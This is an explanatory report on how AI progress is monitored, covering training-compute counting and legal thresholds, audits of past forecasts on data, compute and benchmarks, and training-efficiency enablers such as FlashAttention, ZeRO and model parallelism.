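# Low-profile enablers of AI progress and how monitoring can catch them early

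## What AI progress monitors count and what they leave out

AI progress monitoring measures how capable AI systems are, how fast they improve and who has the means to build them. Research groups, government agencies and AI companies do it to forecast, to enforce laws or to decide when a model needs more safety testing. Most of them start with the computing power used to train a model, usually called "compute". Compute accounts for a large part of the progress since 2010. Much of the rest comes from enablers, which are tools, techniques, datasets and components that let the same chips or the same budget yield more capability. Nobody keeps a register of these enablers, which include better filters for training text and faster links between chips.

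### How developers make and run a language model

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would have predicted that batch better. Developers judge the result by pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

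Post-training follows pretraining, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants during post-training, and Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on any of it. The claim in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) that such enhancement typically needs much less compute than pretraining is now out of date. A September 2025 analysis in *AI software progress*, a collection of work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, explains that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

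Inference means running a finished model to produce output. One answer takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but models produce a great many answers. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2021 figure from Amazon's cloud business that put inference at 90% of its machine-learning workload. Since then, developers have also learned to increase capability at this stage by letting a model reason at length before it replies.

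### Counting training compute

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. For an ordinary language model there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each training token. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds another 4. The rule leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the text. For models that use only part of the network for each token, the parameter count should include only the active parameters.

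Pretraining a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives roughly that number of tokens for leading models at the time. Running the model needs only the forward pass, so each output token takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP. The model could process about 45 trillion tokens for its users before inference used as much compute as pretraining.

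### Why regulators count compute

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost, and nobody can take back a published paper. Talent is hard to measure and, in a free society, hard to restrict. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, so an inspector can count them and read their speed off a specification sheet. Whoever holds the chips can also cut off a user's access. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a facility of that kind needs permits and a power supply.

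The chip supply chain is also narrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in the chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item on the control list for dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Ownership of chips is more spread out than their production. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute.

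Compute has been a useful indicator of capability for regulators. Pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow together, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Developers acted on it. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, much faster than chips became cheaper. Belfield adds a practical reason that probably did as much as the scaling evidence to get compute into law. Developers know the size of a training run before it starts, but regulators often find out what a model can do only after training, or even after release.

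A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy applies to a model or its developer. Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP. Caputo explains that a general-purpose model above this threshold is presumed to have "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were missing and member states were slow to prepare. Those rules are in a different chapter from the ones for general-purpose models, and the postponement does not affect the 10^25 threshold. The Commission must keep the criteria current, however, so anyone drafting a rule around the number should take it from the consolidated text.

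California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. The threshold came from a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the administration, objected to a proposed US threshold of 10^25. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put leading models at around 10^27 FLOP and said the lower threshold would burden smaller developers.

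Both numbers are still in use, but the higher one no longer separates the most capable models from the rest. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Kaplan's figures as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The totals include post-training, according to a clarification from Anthropic cited in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Sacks's 10^27 may still hold for the very largest models, since Kaplan's statement covers most of the Claude models, not all.

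Vladimir Nesov, a careful outside commenter who estimates model sizes from public information, had guessed that the one quantity everybody agrees to count was about 3 × 10^26 for one Claude line. In the discussion under backslashN's post, he redid the calculation, supposing that the real figure was four times lower.

Chips are easier to count than the computation they perform. Training compute is the number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time, where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the workload achieves. Suppose an observer knows that 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second (about that of an H100), trained one model for 23 days. At 20% utilisation, the total is about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40%, it is about 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold of 10^25. Well-tuned training runs reach 35 to 50% utilisation and poorly tuned ones 10 to 20%, but the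 observer cannot tell from the chip count which kind this was.

### Effective compute

Even an exact total misses something, because a FLOP buys more capability each year. Forecasters correct for this with a second quantity:

effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency gain since a reference date

The compute efficiency gain is the factor by which improvements have cut the training compute needed for a given capability. If a developer today can match a model from the reference date with a third of the compute, the gain is 3. The 70-billion-parameter model above would then have an effective compute of about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer using the methods of the reference date would have needed that much compute, nearly twice the EU threshold, to build its equal. The model would still cross neither the EU nor the Californian threshold, because both count physical operations and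 its physical total is below both.

Lawmakers have reasons to prefer FLOP totals, the cruder measure. An auditor can reconstruct a FLOP total from a company's logs, but efficiency gains can't be measured directly. Epoch AI estimates them statistically by comparing the capabilities of leading models with the compute used to train them and calculating how much of the improvement compute doesn't explain. This can only be done once the models exist. The estimate also depends on which capability the analyst picks, because a change in training may save a lot of compute on mathematics problems but very little on predicting ordinary text. Epoch's newsletter has called this kind of progress the "least understood driver" of AI.

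### Who watches progress now

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* publishes running estimates of training compute, hardware and costs. Epoch AI also combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Epoch AI, growth sped up by 90% in its index in April 2024 and by 40% in METR's measure in October 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. METR also checks companies' own risk assessments. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on Anthropic's internal tests and other evidence that the public cannot see.

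Government AI institutes, such as those in Britain and the United States, test models for dangerous abilities. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for this. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that on 2 August 2026 the office gained the power to demand access to leading models, with an evaluation unit of 36 people. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), in November the office presented a stocktaking of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, a wider scope than a compute threshold suggests.

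Export-control offices monitor chips. The US office rates a chip by multiplying its peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, and it also looks at memory bandwidth.

AI companies have published the least about AI progress, even though they see the most of it. This has begun to change. OpenAI released its pretraining loss over time in November 2026, and Anthropic released its own in December. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three further measures: how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and where its compute goes.

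### The layers between a chip and a useful answer

The table shows the steps from a chip to an AI model's answer and marks what someone outside the developer routinely counts.

| Layer | What it determines | Counted routinely? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made and sold | How much hardware exists | Yes |
| Data centres and power | Where large runs can take place | Mostly, from permits, images and power use |
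| Interconnect (links between chips, servers and sites) and memory | How long chips wait for data | Rated speeds yes, achieved speeds no |
| Number format (bits per number) | Operations per second from each chip | What chips support yes, what developers use no |
| Training software | Utilisation | No, though a few developers publish it |
| The training run | Total FLOP | Yes, by legal duty or outside estimate |
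| Data pipeline | How much the model learns from each token | No, except at times the number of tokens |
| Model design and training method | Capability per FLOP | Only by estimate, after release |
| Post-training | Skills and conduct | Its FLOP in some totals, its methods no |
| Inference software | Cost and speed of each answer | Prices yes, real costs no |
| Scaffold | What the model can do with tools and repeated attempts | No |
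| Finished capability | What users can get done | Yes, by tests on released models |

Some data pipelines and post-training methods rely on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Inference software manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model does not have to reprocess all the earlier text for each new token. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, extra attempts or other agents to work with.

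The gains a monitor misses depend on which metric it tracks. Better training software can double chip utilisation, and an accurate FLOP total will capture the full gain, but a register of chips will show no change. Cleaner data leaves the FLOP total unchanged, and the improvement appears first in pretraining loss, which, as Kaplan notes, companies rarely share.

Gains from reinforcement learning also don't show up in pretraining loss. Radar Digital cites figures from Kaplan in which three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic did not run all the tests behind that index in the same configuration, so the exact gaps should be read with some caution, but someone tracking only loss would have seen almost no difference between the models. Scaffolds leave the model itself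 unchanged, so testers can find out what a good scaffold adds only by building one.

Measures of compute also miss part of the growth in the capacity to run models. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 has to come from something other than added compute. This gain also matters for training, because reinforcement learning consists largely of a model generating attempts, and developers can now generate more of them with the same compute.

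Forecasters may have expected a gain in an uncounted layer, such as chip-to-chip links or data filtering, but had no data series to plot it on. A monitoring regime that treats every such case as a failure of foresight will misdirect its effort. Which enablers did forecasters and monitors actually miss? For those, what record would have shown the change sooner, and who would have held it?

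## Checking which enablers were really unforecast

An enabler can look like a surprise because nobody forecast it, or only because nobody checked what people had already written about it. Telling which requires dated statements from before the outcome was known. A fair number of these exist. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on 111 AI questions from the prediction site Metaculus, and 69 of the questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Fewer such statements exist for the largest changes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

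### How to audit a miss

The auditor first writes down what the enabler changed and by how much, for example "the stock of usable training text grew fivefold". The auditor then sets a cut-off date before the change showed up in published results, and searches only for statements older than that. The search covers tournaments and prediction sites, as well as the places where engineers write, such as conference papers, chip specifications and release notes for training software. For each statement, the auditor records the date, the number, the range and any conditions. A statement without a number counts as a mention, not a forecast.

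Each case then goes into one of four classes:

- Unforeseen: no statement from before the cut-off names the enabler.
- Mis-sized or mistimed: somebody named it but got its effect or its date wrong.
- Known but uncounted: engineers had published it or were using it, and no monitor had a number for it.
- Well forecast: the outcome fell inside a stated range that was narrow enough to be useful.

The class of enabler matters because each class requires a different fix. Enablers that were known but not counted require a data series, while those whose size was misjudged require a better model or quicker revision. More forecasting probably won't help with unforeseen enablers, which a monitor will have to catch by testing finished models.

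Whether an enabler counts as unforeseen also depends on whose forecasts are checked, since chip designers can be familiar with something that a regulator's accounts of AI progress omit. The label is always provisional, because a search that finds no earlier forecast may have missed one.

### When text would run out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected when training sets for language models would catch up with the world's stock of high-quality text, meaning books, scientific papers, news and filtered web pages. The largest training set held about 2 trillion words, and such sets were doubling in size about every 16 months. The stock was about 9 trillion words and was growing by 4 to 5% a year. The median estimate for when training sets would catch up was mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025.

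Training sets did reach that size. Leading models have used about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. But developers didn't run out of data, because the usable stock was far larger than the 2022 estimate. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) raised that estimate to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and moved the expected date of running out to 2028.

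Two findings from 2023 account for most of the change. The 2022 estimate treated high-quality text as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated collections, which gave about 10 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues then found that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated text. Because the web is much bigger, this raised the estimate fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found that developers can train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. Together, these factors give 100 to 250 trillion tokens, close to the published figure.

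A stock 10 to 25 times larger lasts another 4.4 to 6.1 years at the growth rate measured in 2022. By April 2024, however, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, put the growth of training data at 200% a year, according to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*. At that rate the larger stock lasts only another two or three years, whereas the published date moved by about four years.

Filtering belongs in the mis-sized class. The 2022 paper mentions that researchers might learn to extract good data from poor sources with automatic quality metrics, but it doesn't quantify the possibility. Repeated passes are better described as known but uncounted. In January 2022, *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) had described passing data through a network several times as an ordinary part of machine learning. The data forecast counted only unique words, so a second pass added nothing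 to the total.

Both findings needed to correct the forecast were published in 2023, but the revision did not come out until June 2024. Stanford's AI Index, a widely read annual report, still gave the old date in April 2024, the same week Sevilla told Semafor that Epoch AI had changed its estimate. A monitor who reran the calculation when the papers came out could have cut the detection lag by months.

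It is too early to score the revised forecast, which has an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. In its central case, training runs reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, one five-hundredth of that. If other developers are in a similar position, the stock of text will last longer than forecast, unless they train small models on unusually large amounts of text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training on 100 times more text than is standard for a model's size would exhaust the stock by 2025.

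### How long compute could keep growing

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser wrote *AI and Compute* for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. OpenAI researchers had found in 2018 that compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser asked how long anyone could pay for that growth.

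A petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, and cost about $450 at Google's advertised prices. If the trend had continued, the largest run at the end of 2021 would have taken just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. By May 2023 a single run would have cost as much as finding the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion), and by June 2026 as much as the US economy produces in a year.

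Doubling the compute available per dollar every two years would have delayed the June 2026 date by only 11 months. Chip supply set a similar limit. By the end of 2025, one training run would have needed every accelerator in every data centre for three years, and a tenfold error in the chip count would have shifted that date by a year. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

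They were right. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days in 2020, when the trend line stood at 20,000. The Metaculus question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* resolved at 31,700 and, for a later date, at 321,000, which is less than a third of what the trend implied for the end of 2021. Even the 10^27 FLOP that David Sacks attributed to leading models in November 2026 is only about 11.6 million petaFLOPS-days, which the old trend would have reached around the end of 2022. Compute growth was therefore well forecast, and the forecast held up because the curve was so steep that large errors in the price or supply estimates moved the date very little.

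A reader might have drawn much less accurate conclusions about AI progress. Sastry and colleagues report that growth slowed to a doubling about every six months, which is still fourfold a year. Lohn and Musser had advised policymakers to prioritize talent over outspending rivals on compute, and CSET's follow-up work, in its *Summary of Scaling AI*, suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing. By March 2024, however, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) was projecting that effective compute could reach about a million times GPT-4's within expected limits on cost and hardware.

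The weaker judgements in the 2022 paper concern enablers, all of which its authors already knew about. They credited shorter number formats with making Nvidia's newest processors two to three times faster at training than those of 2017, but thought the technique was close to its practical limits. They thought mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, were less capable in any one area than the largest single models.

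They worried most about traffic between chips. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, was already spread across 280 chips, and they called managing this traffic arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Engineers evidently managed it, since the largest training runs have grown about 88-fold since GPT-3 by Metaculus's figure and about 3,000-fold by Sacks's. An auditor would classify interconnect and the software for splitting models across chips as "mis-sized".

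Utilisation would have been an early sign. In a 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy assumed that training runs achieved a third of their chips' peak speed. By 2022, Cotra had noted that the figure had risen to around half, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

Forecasters keep predicting that compute growth will slow. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it, so a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. At the time, OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI later put growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If the two figures are comparable, growth has not slowed yet. The 2025 forecast also allowed for training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, so an auditor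 should score forecasts of the stock of compute and the size of training runs separately.

### Maths and other test scores

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on various risks. The organisers have since scored the first 38 questions, in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

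Participants badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% probability to the result that models achieved on MATH (competition problems), and AI experts had given it 21.4%. The corresponding probabilities were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), and 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY (questions about long texts). In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%.

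These four outcomes are more like one miss than four, because better language models drove all of them. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the miss.

Benchmark scores can't show which enabler the participants missed, but the tournament also asked about inputs, where errors are easier to trace. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Superforecasters also expected algorithms to become 1.2 to 1.6 times more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's range was 1.6 to 4.5. The efficiency comparison is rough because the tournament question covered only image recognition and Epoch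 AI drew on research that came out after the tournament closed.

The participants' written reasons suggest that poor records hurt their forecasts as much as poor judgement did. Some used outdated chip prices and so predicted that the lowest future price would be higher than the current one. One team complained that the reference table for algorithmic efficiency had only a few entries and rarely changed. Another thought training costs were stuck at around $10 million.

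Several teams also argued that a shortage of text would keep models small. One cited *chinchilla's wild implications*, a 2022 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. Villalobos and colleagues had built their 2022 data forecast on the same post. The two misses therefore share a cause, and an auditor who counts them separately will overstate how often forecasters are wrong.

### Forecasts that held up

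Individual participants in the tournament, including superforecasters, did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat this rule either. This is partly because many of the 38 questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even a rule that assumed no change did better overall than individual forecasters, though it can't have done well on MATH.

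A later survey gives a better test for AI. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with what happened.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
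| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

They had some advantages over the tournament's participants. They forecast about one year ahead instead of two or three, and o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, was already on the scoreboard. Half of them also expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, which probably made them less likely to forecast too low.

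Forecasters underestimated Cybench results most, and Epoch AI found that many of those who explained their answers had not extrapolated the existing trend. The revenue baseline was out of date, but correcting it would have closed only about $3 billion of the $14 billion gap between forecast and actual revenue.

One argument for not worrying much about individual misses is that independent errors partly cancel. Suppose 25 independent enablers each contribute about 1 unit of progress, give or take 1 unit. The uncertainty of the total grows with the square root of the number of enablers, so it is 5 units on a total of 25, or 20%. A forecaster could be wrong about nearly every enabler and still get the total about right, which would explain why extending a trend works so well.

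The averaging argument needs many enablers of similar size whose effects don't move together, and that condition sometimes fails. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted the jump in Epoch AI's capability index around the time reasoning models arrived. Compute also followed a trend, doubling every 3.4 months, until budgets limited it. A regulator who relies on a single count, such as training FLOP, also loses the benefit of averaging, because many gains don't show up in it.

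### Hindsight and famous successes

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome, once it is known, as more predictable than it was. The 2022 data paper lists eight reasons why its forecast might be wrong. One is the extraction of good text from poor sources, which in hindsight looks like a warning that everyone ignored. Others include large amounts of road video from self-driving cars and governments recording people's screens on a large scale. The paper gives no probability for any of the eight, and a reader in 2022 had no particular reason to pick out filtering.

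Auditors can limit the bias by setting the rules for each class before reading the old documents. It also helps if the person doing the sorting doesn't know whether the enabler turned out to matter, though this is hard to arrange for a well-known enabler.

Selection causes a similar problem. People audit the enablers that became famous, and nearly all of those had a promising early paper. Suppose an indicator flags 9 of 10 enablers that later mattered, but also 90 of 200 techniques that came to little. An audit of only the 10 successes would miss the false alarms. Only 9 of the 99 alarms are real, so a monitor who acted on each one would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

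An audit therefore needs a list of techniques that seemed promising but produced little, taken from documents from the same period. Cotra's 2020 forecast named optical, quantum and reversible computing as possible sources of cheaper computation in the long run. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay series on forecasting compute, gave optical and quantum computing as examples of new hardware to keep evaluating. One tournament team mentioned quantum computing to justify its highest forecasts.

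Lohn and Musser called quantum and neuromorphic chips (the latter imitate neurons) largely theoretical and did not expect them to matter before the compute trend broke. Neither trains leading models today, so the forecast was good, but a history that covers only surprises would omit it. An indicator that would have flagged optical computing in 2020 as strongly as it flagged better text filtering isn't much use to a monitor.

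### Dates for the main enablers

The table collects the dated evidence, with independent forecasters counted as monitors. A dash means the works discussed above give no date, and earlier records may well exist. Because the dates come largely from forecasters' own writing, the table is biased towards enablers that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many went unforeseen. It is better at showing delays between a first mention and a first number, as with text filtering.

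| Enabler | First publication | Wide adoption | First appearance in a monitor's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | — | In a leading model by 2020 (GPT-3) | 2020 (Cotra: about 6× over 20 years, together with interconnect, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*) |
| Faster interconnect | — | — | 2020 (Cotra, in the same estimate) |
| Higher utilisation | — | About 50% by 2022 | 2020 (Cotra assumed a third) |
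| Splitting a model across chips | — | In a leading model by 2021 (Megatron-Turing NLG) | January 2022 (Lohn and Musser) |
| Mixture of experts | — | In trillion-parameter models by 2021 | January 2022 (Lohn and Musser) |
| Careful filtering of web text | 2023, for the finding that it can beat curated text | — | 2022 as a possibility (Villalobos and colleagues); 2024 with a number (Villalobos and colleagues) |
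| Repeated passes over the same text | 2023, for the finding that little is lost | — | 2024 with a number (Villalobos and colleagues) |
| Synthetic (AI-generated) training data | — | — | 2022, without a number (Villalobos and colleagues) |
| Small models trained on extra text, to make inference cheaper | — | In a leading open model by 2024 (Llama 3) | 2024 (Villalobos and colleagues) |
| Reasoning models | — | — | By early 2025, in the AI Digest survey's starting scores (Epoch AI) |
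| Distillation, KV cache savings, scaffolds, training across sites | — | — | — |

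## Tracking training software and number formats

By January 2022, forecasters had written about higher utilisation, shorter number formats and splitting models across chips, but had no regular measurements of any of them. All three affect how much training a developer gets out of chips it already owns.

### Why chips wait for data

Most AI models train on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have a large memory beside the processor and a small, much faster one on it. Nvidia's A100, a leading chip in 2022, has 40 to 80 gigabytes of the large memory, which delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. Its on-chip memory holds about 20 megabytes but delivers around 19 terabytes a second, according to *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022).

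When a chip multiplies two large matrices, it uses each number many times after loading it, so the speed of arithmetic is the limit. In many other steps, the chip does only an operation or two on each number before writing it back, so the arithmetic units sit idle until more data arrives. The problem has got worse because manufacturers have raised arithmetic speed faster than memory speed.

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the usual formula for utilisation:

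utilisation = tokens per second × FLOP needed per token ÷ peak FLOP per second

The peak must be the one for the number format in use. Engineers also track "GPU utilisation", which can stay high while the chip is mostly waiting for memory, so a monitor should ask which of the two measures a company means.

### How FlashAttention works

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token use information from other tokens. For every token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It compares each token's query with the other tokens' keys to get scores. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output for that token is the weighted sum of the values. A text of N tokens produces an N × N table of scores. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that handles up to 1,024 tokens and uses 64 numbers per query,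 the table for a full-length text is 16 times larger than the queries.

Standard software used to write this whole table to the large memory, read it back to apply softmax, write out the weights and read those back too. FlashAttention never writes out the table:

1. The software cuts the queries, keys and values into tiles small enough for on-chip memory.
2. It loads one tile of each and computes their scores on the chip.
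3. For each row, it keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of e^(score − m) so far, and the output so far.
4. When a new tile contains a larger score, it scales down the old sum and the old output to match, then adds the new tile's contribution.
5. It saves the output and the running figures to the large memory and discards the scores.

The rescaling is needed because softmax divides by the sum of a whole row, and the chip never holds a whole row at once. Suppose the first tile contains the scores 2 and 1. Then m is 2 and the sum is 1 + e^(−1), or about 1.37. If the next tile contains a 3, m becomes 3 and the sum becomes 1.37 × e^(−1) + 1, or about 1.50, the same as if all three scores had been processed together. The result is exact, whereas many earlier methods for speeding up attention were approximate.

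FlashAttention recomputes the attention scores for the backward pass instead of storing them. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, the arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion FLOP, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. At the A100's memory speed, moving 40.3 gigabytes takes 20 to 27 milliseconds, so data movement accounted for roughly half to two-thirds of the old running time. An auditor who counted every executed operation would have recorded 13% more compute for the same piece of training.

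Whole training runs sped up by less, and the size of the speedup depended on the software used for comparison. Training a small GPT-2 took 2.7 days, compared with 9.5 days using the popular Hugging Face software and 4.7 days using Nvidia's better-tuned Megatron-LM. Training BERT, a model that reads short texts, was 15% faster than the existing speed record.

Attention also needed up to 20 times less memory. This let Dao and colleagues train the first Transformer (the standard design for language models) to beat chance on Path-X, a test in which the model reads an image as about 16,000 tokens and decides whether a path joins two points. It scored 61.4%, while earlier Transformers had either done no better than chance or run out of memory.

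Later versions of FlashAttention have superseded these figures. Version 2 spread the work better across the chip, and version 3 adapted the software to Nvidia's H100. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) rewrote it for the B200 in *FlashAttention-4*. The B200 has more than twice the H100's peak speed at matrix multiplication but computes exponentials no faster per processing unit, and softmax needs an exponential for every score. For a typical tile, the exponentials now take as long as the matrix multiplications, at 1,024 clock cycles for each of the two steps, so version 4 computes some of the exponentials with polynomials on other parts of the chip. It reaches up to 71% of the B200's peak speed. Nvidia measured it at up to 3.6 times the speed of version 2 on the same chip, a gain that came entirely from software.

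### Splitting a model across chips

A chip's memory also limits how large a model it can train. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) breaks down how training uses that memory. With 16-bit numbers, each parameter takes 2 bytes, and so does its gradient (the direction in which training should change it). The optimiser, which makes the changes, adds a 32-bit copy of the parameter and two running averages, at 4 bytes each, bringing the total to 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 1.5 billion parameters therefore takes 3 gigabytes to store but at least 24 to train.

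In ordinary data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model's parameters, gradients and optimiser data, and works on a different batch of text. ZeRO gives each chip only a slice. Splitting the optimiser data cuts memory per chip about fourfold, and splitting the gradients as well cuts it about eightfold. Splitting the parameters too reduces memory in proportion to the number of chips, but increases communication by 50%. A trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes, which is 16 gigabytes per chip when all three are split across 1,024 chips.

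*Megatron-LM* (2019) splits the calculation within each layer across several chips. This works well inside one server, where links are fast. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that across two servers, it ran a 40-billion-parameter model at less than 5% of the chips' peak speed. With part of ZeRO added, they ran a 100-billion-parameter model on 400 chips at more than 38 trillion FLOP per second per chip, over seven times as fast as in the two-server test.

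In April 2021, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues reported in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that they had combined three ways of dividing the work of training and run training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips at 52% of peak throughput. This public figure covered training steps rather than a complete run, but it is the kind of record that would have helped forecasters. It came nine months before Lohn and Musser warned about traffic between chips, and Cotra did not note the rise in utilisation until 2022.

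Nvidia has since replaced much of this approach. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) show in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* that five common ways of splitting a model are special cases of one scheme. Their software fetches each slice of the parameters just before the multiplication that needs it, which saves memory without delaying the computation. It ran 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast as a tuned version of the older approach on a large test model. On 12,288 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, it trained a model with 2 trillion parameters at 1,060 trillion FLOP per second per chip.

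### PyTorch, Triton and cheap fine-tuning

Most researchers never write this kind of software themselves. They describe a model in Python using PyTorch, an open-source framework that handles the gradients and the chip instructions. PyTorch now includes its own form of ZeRO's full splitting. Version 2.0, released in March 2023, added FlashAttention to PyTorch's standard attention function ten months after the paper appeared. For monitoring, the date a technique is added to PyTorch is probably a better sign of wide use than its publication date.

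Programs that run on a GPU are called kernels, and writing a fast one used to require CUDA, Nvidia's low-level programming system. Dao and colleagues named this requirement as a limitation of their own work. Triton, which Philippe Tillet, H. T. Kung and David Cox introduced in 2019, lets a programmer write code in terms of tiles while a compiler handles most of the memory details.

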